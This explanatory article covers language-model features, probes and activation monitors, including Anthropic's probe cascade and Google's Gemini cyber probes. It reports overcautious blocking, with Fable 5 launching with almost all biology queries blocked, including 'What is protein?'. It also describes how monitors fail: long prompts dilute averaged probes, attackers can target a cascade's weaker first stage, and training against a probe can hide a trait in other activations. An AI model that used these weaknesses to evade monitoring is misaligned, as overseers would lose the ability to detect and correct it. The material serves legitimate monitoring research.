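# Using a language model's internal features to monitor it and to shape its training

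## What is a feature inside a model, and what can be done with one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. It computes many thousands of numbers to make each prediction, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They have found patterns in the numbers that track recognisable concepts, such as harmful intent in a request, doubt about a fact, or a cheerful tone. They call these patterns features.

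Once someone has located a feature, they can monitor it while the model runs and raise an alarm when it becomes strong. They can also steer the model by altering the feature, which changes what the model writes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring and steering as the traditional uses, and proposes using features to supply the reward from which a model learns. Its authors work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work and has produced much of the published evidence on training with features, so tests by outsiders carry extra weight.

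Developers can monitor a model by reading what it writes, including its reasoning before an answer, but this method is getting weaker, which makes monitoring the model's internal features more pressing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads the model's internal numbers does not depend on the model writing everything down.

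### From text to activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is usually thousands of entries long in current models. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests picturing the vector as a running total, the "residual stream", that each layer adds to or subtracts from. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

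From here on, "activation" means the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token conversation in a 60-layer model therefore produces 60,000 activations. Any of them might carry the concept somebody is looking for, so finding it involves choosing which layer and tokens to examine.

### Concepts as directions

If an activation had only two numbers, you could plot it as a point on a sheet of paper and draw a direction as an arrow. The linear representation hypothesis is, roughly, that concepts correspond to directions, and that a concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along its arrow.

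The simplest way to find a trait's direction is to subtract one average from another. For flattery, a researcher runs the model on a set of flattering texts and a set of neutral ones, then averages the activations for each set. If the flattering texts average (3, 1) and the neutral texts average (1, 1), the flattery direction is the difference, (2, 0).

Suppose a new text has activation (2.5, 4). We score it by multiplying it by the direction entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 5. The midpoint between the two averages, (2, 1), scores 4, so the new text falls on the flattering side. To steer the model away from flattery, we can subtract the direction from the activation and let the remaining layers continue from (0.5, 4). That point scores 1, which is lower than the average neutral text's score of 2, so subtracting the whole direction overshoots. Subtracting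 half of it would give a score of 3. People who steer models have to tune the strength of this change, and tuning it doesn't guarantee that steering will work reliably on new inputs.

The 4 in the new activation did not affect the score, because both groups averaged 1 in that position. A value that far from the average may mean the new text is quite unlike anything the researcher collected, but the score does not reflect this.

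A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead of taking it from the averages. It usually computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the positive examples and low for the others. This lets the probe give little weight to an entry of $h$ that differs between the groups on average but also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. It describes a check called the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its score on the real ones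 is little evidence about the concept.

Averages and probes both require somebody to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components,

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and each strength $f_i$ is zero for most inputs. A typical training objective penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total of the strengths. With two numbers, the activation (3, 4) could be 3 of the direction (1, 0) plus 4 of (0, 1), or simply 5 of the direction (0.6, 0.8). The penalty favours the single component. Afterwards people, or other models, look at the texts on which a component is strong and give it a label. One LessWrong discussion, *i am the golden gate bridge*, summarises Anthropic's application of the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which yielded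 millions of components. They included one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and they responded to the same concept across languages and in images as well as text.

How literally to take the word "direction" is still an open question. A 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that existing methods could handle features that occupy several dimensions without much trouble, as long as features add up and scale linearly. If they do not, the methods need rethinking. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that representations have a lot of curved structure that current tools handle poorly.

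### Single neurons

Each MLP also contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has its own direction, which requires no separate training. Early interpretability work studied neurons, but the field largely moved away from them because many respond to mixtures of inputs that seem unrelated (Anthropic, 2023). A famous example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, which SAEs were meant to separate.

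In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its early evidence. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its output. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

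The 90% figure is rough, and Cammarata treats it that way. It depends on the cut-off for weak firings and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different tools, models and measures, so the gap between them doesn't measure improvement.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated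 concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron can have one clear effect and still fire on a confusing variety of inputs.

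*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that few neurons matter on any given token. The model studied sends each token through only some of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could also distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison.

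Outside researchers have confirmed part of this picture and complicated it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. The share falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is a lot of neurons to interpret, even if each one is clear. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate but plans a labelling study. Other sceptics object to the framing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob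 Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has the more practical comparison for someone who just wants a usable feature. Neurons selected without training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

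### Reading a feature and writing to it

A probe can read a concept from an activation even if the model doesn't use that information. Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers, which average (3, 3) for flattering texts and (1, 1) for neutral ones. A probe that looks only at the first number is as accurate as one that looks only at the second. But if the later layers use only the second number, changing the first won't affect the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that researchers can find out which direction the model uses, if any, by changing each one and seeing whether behaviour changes.

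Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this kind of test on a probe for true and false statements. They broke the probe's direction into SAE components and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. They then removed components that ranked high on both lists, components that ranked high only for alignment, and random components, while checking that the model remained coherent. Alignment with the probe did not identify the components the model was using. Adding information about how the components fire recovered substantially more of them.

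Activations can also affect a model's output when they contain little readable information about it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in a vision model that counts objects. Swapping the activations of image patches in the middle layers could change the model's answer, even though those activations contained only weak information about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same kind of patch, but altering those patches had no effect.

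A probe can still serve as a monitor, since monitoring needs only a correlation that holds up, and some developers already run probes on live traffic. Steering works only if the feature helps cause the output. A readable signal may be a by-product that doesn't affect the output, so *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

### Post-training, reward and drift

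Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so a pretrained model asked for the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training teaches it to answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Tülu 3, a fully public recipe, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers.

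In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, the response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Reward shaping changes the reward by adding or subtracting a term. To discourage flattery, a developer could use $r - \lambda s$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s$ is the flattery feature's score and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that score.

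Any such reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model that chases it hard enough can score well while getting worse. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the starting model whose weights stay fixed. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to responses. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to the starting model.

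Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of responses to a prompt, a preferred $y_c$ and a rejected $y_r$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

The two fractions show how much each response's probability has changed since training began. The loss depends only on the gap between them, and it falls as the preferred response's fraction grows relative to the rejected one's. As Lambert points out, DPO often makes both responses less likely, with the rejected one's probability falling further, and it is not well understood where the lost probability goes.

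### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor turns activations or text into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but tends to raise the false negative rate. The share of alarms that are correct depends on both rates and on how common harm is. Among a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

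Researchers use AUROC to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A high AUROC can still be misleading. Suppose 1% of harmless texts score above every harmful text and the other 99% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.99, but the monitor catches no harmful texts at any false positive rate under 1%.

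### When conditions change

All these measurements hold for the data and model used to make them. If the data or model in actual use is different, that difference is called a distribution shift, and there are three kinds for features.

The inputs can change. New languages, longer conversations or users who disguise their requests can all produce activations like (2.5, 4), whose second number was far from both averages. The flattery score was based on the assumption that this distance made no difference.

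The model can change while the tool stays the same. If an update adds 1.5 to the first number of every activation, neutral texts now average (2.5, 1) and score 5, above the old threshold of 4, so the monitor flags the typical harmless text. The AUROC is unchanged because every score rose by the same amount. Real updates may not shift every activation equally, and Goodfire lists drift in the meaning of a model's components among the unsolved problems of using interpretability during training.

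Training can also act on the feature itself. If a developer penalises the flattery score, the model can lower it by flattering less or by moving flattery into the second number. If it moves flattery, flattering texts average (1, 3) and score the same as neutral ones, but the model flatters as much as ever. Goodfire acknowledges that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way. To counter this, Prasad and colleagues compute the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the model as it reads the trained model's text. The trained model then gains nothing by rearranging its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that the frozen copy scores wrongly.

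## How does a feature become a monitor for live traffic?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about chemistry, and the company running it wants to stop any answer that would help someone make a weapon. The model computes numbers called activations for the user's words and its own. The software normally discards them once the model has used them, but a probe can read them first.

### From activation to action

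For each token, the probe computes the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, called a logit, and $\sigma$ turns it into a score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, which means the probe estimates a 50% chance of harm.

One token is weak evidence. A harmless essay on food poisoning might contain a word or two that push the score up, so monitors usually smooth the scores before comparing them with a threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, used an exponential moving average:

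$$m_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. Token scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give averages of 0.05, 0.48, 0.29 and 0.19, so the single high score does not raise an alarm. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give averages of 0.05, 0.48, 0.69 and 0.79, which raises an alarm at the third token. The study also tested averaging over the whole prompt, but a short harmful passage in a long document barely changes that average. This version did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study.

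The software then has to respond to the alarm. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that can run probes on live models in two ways. An inline probe makes the model wait for its result and can stop the response. An asynchronous probe processes a queue of activations separately, so it adds no delay but can only record what it finds. Anyone running an inline probe must also choose whether the system will "fail open" and let the response continue or "fail closed" and cut it off if the probe crashes or takes too long.

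Even an inline probe can stop a response slightly late. vLLM, a common program for serving language models, processes many users' requests together and checks for cancelled ones only between steps, so a flagged response gains at least one more token before it stops. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* by holding each token back until its score arrived.

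What the user sees depends on the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Claude Fable usually passes a flagged request to a less capable Opus model and notifies the user. Fable blocks some requests instead, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and it can stop a response midway. The checks also cover files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

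### Why a probe is cheap

In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and treats the probe's added computation as effectively zero. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) points to the same saving in computation.

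Serving a probe still adds some overhead, because the activations have to reach it and the response may have to wait for it. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI measured this overhead on the company's Beam model with 64 simultaneous users. Their probe is larger than a linear one, with about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of the conversation. When it shared one of the model's four graphics processors, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the throughput loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

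Khatri tested a small neural-network probe on GPT-2, a tiny model, using a slow laptop. The probe took about 160 microseconds per activation. Eight such probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time GPT-2 took to produce the token. On a graphics processor, the model would produce each token much faster, so the same probes would take a larger share of the time.

### Training on labels for whole exchanges

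Anthropic's system is the best-documented case of a probe built for live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced its predecessor, which used one language model to monitor the user's prompt and another to monitor the response as it streamed. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

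According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of traffic. Its two classifiers each checked only one side of the conversation, so they could miss harm that is obvious only when the prompt and response are read together. The researchers first replaced them with a single "exchange classifier" that checks both. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so they turned to probes to reduce it.

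Each exchange in the probe's training data is labeled as a whole, either harmful or harmless, but the monitor has to score a response while the model is still writing it. This causes a problem if we train the probe to predict the label at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent paragraph, after which one gives dangerous instructions and the other does not. That paragraph then appears in the training data once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". If the probe's score there is $p$, the total loss is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so the probe learns to give an innocent paragraph a score of 0.5.

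Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first is to average the logits over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's logit at token $t$. They used $M = 16$, and both much smaller and much larger windows did worse. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, that one token alone would score above 0.999. The average logit is −1.4, which gives a score of 0.2. In deployment they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which needs to remember only one number between tokens.

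The second change is to weight the loss towards the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the exchange's label, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest logits.

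Suppose a harmful exchange looks innocent until the end, and its four positions have smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight, and the loss is 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be 3.03, almost all of it from the first three positions, even though their low scores were correct. If a harmless exchange has the same four logits, the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 0.78 for equal weights. So training penalises one confident false alarm heavily, which makes sense when one alarm is enough to end a response. The probe also can't avoid the loss by scoring everything low, because the weights always add up to 1 and a harmful exchange with a logit of −4 throughout has a loss of 4.02.

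They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers, or red-teamers, none of whose work had been used in training. A probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change alone reduced that number, and the two together reduced it further. Reading every layer also helped, bringing the share of successful attacks down to about 1.4%. That nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

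Another way to address the problem is to collect better labels. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. They left a chunk unlabelled when the model could not settle on an answer. They applied the same weighted loss within each chunk. In all three of their matched comparisons, a probe trained on chunk labels located the harm better than one trained on a single label for the whole conversation. The probe trained on a single label was better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. A company that wants to block one action and let the rest of a long task continue would want chunk labels, while one that bans accounts may not need them.

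### Rare harm and the second stage

In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a probe that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the rest raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If the company refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 111 innocent requests for every harmful one it stopped.

A cascade sends those 10,089 exchanges, only about 1% of the traffic, to a second monitor that uses more compute. If this monitor keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 81 true and 100 false alarms remain. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the system misses 19 harmful exchanges, up from 10 with the probe alone.

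This arithmetic assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, meaning that the second monitor is as accurate on the harmful exchanges the probe flagged as on other harmful exchanges, and likewise for harmless ones. That is optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that a probe flags will include a lot of toxicology homework and vaccine research, which another monitor may well wrongly flag too. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and 7% of the final alarms would be correct.

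Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* reports that their errors are uncorrelated. Cunningham and colleagues found a weaker correlation between their probe and a language-model classifier than between two language-model classifiers. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result is better evidence about whether the monitors miss the same attacks than about whether they raise false alarms on the same innocent requests.

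Another weakness of a cascade is that, in the simplest design, the second monitor checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may therefore concentrate on the weaker first stage. Ordinary test data can hide this weakness. In their tests, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its more compute-intensive second stage alone, because the first stage screened out exchanges that the second would have wrongly flagged. An attacker looking for gaps in the first stage could undo that advantage.

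### The system Anthropic built

In the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a linear probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score therefore still affects the result of the second stage. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, so a confident classifier can outweigh a moderately confident probe. The first threshold can be fairly low, because crossing it only triggers the second-stage check.

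The researchers tried the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a "shadow deployment", where a monitor runs alongside the product without controlling it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags for refusal. If 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be mistakes.

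The system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, a reduction that came in two steps. The researchers first built a cascade of two language models, which used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. The first model was about a third of the size of the second. It read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. If reading all the traffic with the second model takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43. The researchers then replaced the first model with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalated 5.5% of traffic. This takes about 0.055 units, roughly eight times less than the two-model cascade, so the combined reduction is about 43 times (8 × 5.4). Anthropic estimates the final overhead at roughly 1% of compute if the system is applied to Claude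 Opus 4 traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing overhead, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
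| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline result is an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one. But in the table, the original design, which the researchers rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%. The single exchange classifier and the cascade of two language models, neither of which uses a probe, both refused less than the final system. So monitoring takes much less compute with the probe, but there is little sign that the probe reduced refusals.

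Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak (a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions). This is a strong result for a monitor that uses so little compute, but weaker evidence that the final system is the most robust of the four. With only one vulnerability, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

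### Where to put the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the traffic looks like and what happens after an alarm. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations chosen to be difficult. On new conversations of the same kind, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A developer can therefore learn little from a false positive rate without knowing what kind of harmless cases it was measured on.

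An alarm can also trigger an investigation instead of stopping the response. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI runs activation classifiers on every token its models produce and escalates anomalies to automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to bypass safeguards. They serve as the second stage, which takes more compute, and mainly look for misbehaviour by the model itself.

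Anthropic deliberately accepts many false alarms from the monitors on its Fable models. It describes these monitors broadly as classifiers, so this is evidence about thresholds more than about probes. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it more likely that a jailbreak that gets past the threshold reaches only low-risk material. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging.

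The margin was even wider in biology, where Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing, though queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

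## Does a monitor still work on inputs unlike its training data?

Developers train a monitor on the examples they can collect, but users then paste in whole code repositories, spread a request over several messages, or ask for things the developers didn't think to include. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is the fullest public account of how well probes work on such inputs. In it, Google DeepMind researchers tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini.

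### Google's test for Gemini

Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because so much legitimate work resembles them. A student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked uses much the same words as someone planning a similar attack, and ordinary programming questions are similar too. The probes in the study read activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and classify only the user's input, not the model's reply.

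The researchers deliberately made the training, validation and test sets different. They trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, including only 41 attacks that unfolded over several turns. They used the validation set to choose a threshold and to pick the best of 100 training runs for each design. Its prompts were also short, and none of its ordinary harmless prompts involved coding, while all of those in the test set did. Only the test set had long prompts, which the researchers made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit, while the short attacks stayed under 10,000.

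To compare designs on a single number, the researchers took a weighted average of the error rates:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks on a set of attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are rare and because they wanted to flag almost no ordinary users. They were more willing to flag an occasional student asking a harmless question about security.

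### How a long prompt hides an attack

A probe scores every token, and the developer has to decide how to turn thousands of scores into one. The simplest way is to average them. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the mean probe computes

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, and a request for malware contains ten tokens that score +5 each. If ten harmless tokens scoring −1 each surround them, the average is +2 and the monitor raises an alarm. If 990 such tokens surround the same request, the average is −0.94 and the monitor misses it.

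An attention probe tries to fix this by learning which tokens deserve weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector $y_j$, and then computes

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_k \cdot y_j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_k \cdot y_j}}$$

Each of the $H$ "heads" has two learned vectors, $q_k$ and $v_k$. The head gives each token a score, $v_k \cdot y_j$, and weights that score by $e^{q_k \cdot y_j}$. Suppose a single head gives each harmful token about 20 times the weight of a harmless one ($e^3$ against $e^0$). The 20-token prompt now scores 4.7, well above the threshold, and the 1,000-token prompt scores 0.01, just above it. At 900,000 tokens the score is almost exactly −1, because the many small weights together still outweigh the ten large ones. Attention lets the probe detect harmful tokens in longer prompts,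 but it still misses them in very long ones.

The MultiMax probe drops averaging and keeps only each head's highest score:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

Taking the maximum score gives 5 in the example at any length, but each additional harmless token could set off a false alarm. Suppose each block of ten harmless tokens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a score above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100 blocks and about a 1% chance of a false alarm. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 blocks, and a false alarm is nearly certain. Blocks of real text are not independent, so the true increase will differ, but the maximum never falls as text is added.

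The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then keeps the highest window. For one head, this is

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

If the ten harmful tokens sit together, the best window still scores 5 however long the prompt is. A single odd token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 produces a window score of only −0.4 if the weights are equal, so it no longer raises an alarm by itself. (A head that gave the odd token a large weight could still be fooled.)

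The test results follow the arithmetic closely.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.14% |
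| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The mean and attention probes rarely flag any long prompt, so they raise few false alarms on long harmless prompts but also miss most long attacks. The 20-head MultiMax probe catches every long attack but also flags four out of five harmless prompts.

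An ordinary attention probe can handle long inputs if its training data includes some, as the second-to-last row shows, but training it this way took 22 times the computing resources. The researchers could not fit the whole training set in their accelerators' memory and had to keep moving data in and out. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and each takes two bytes, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt fill about 8 gigabytes. The rolling-window probe came close to the same error without any long prompts in its training data. Its advantage seems to come from the change in length. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design.

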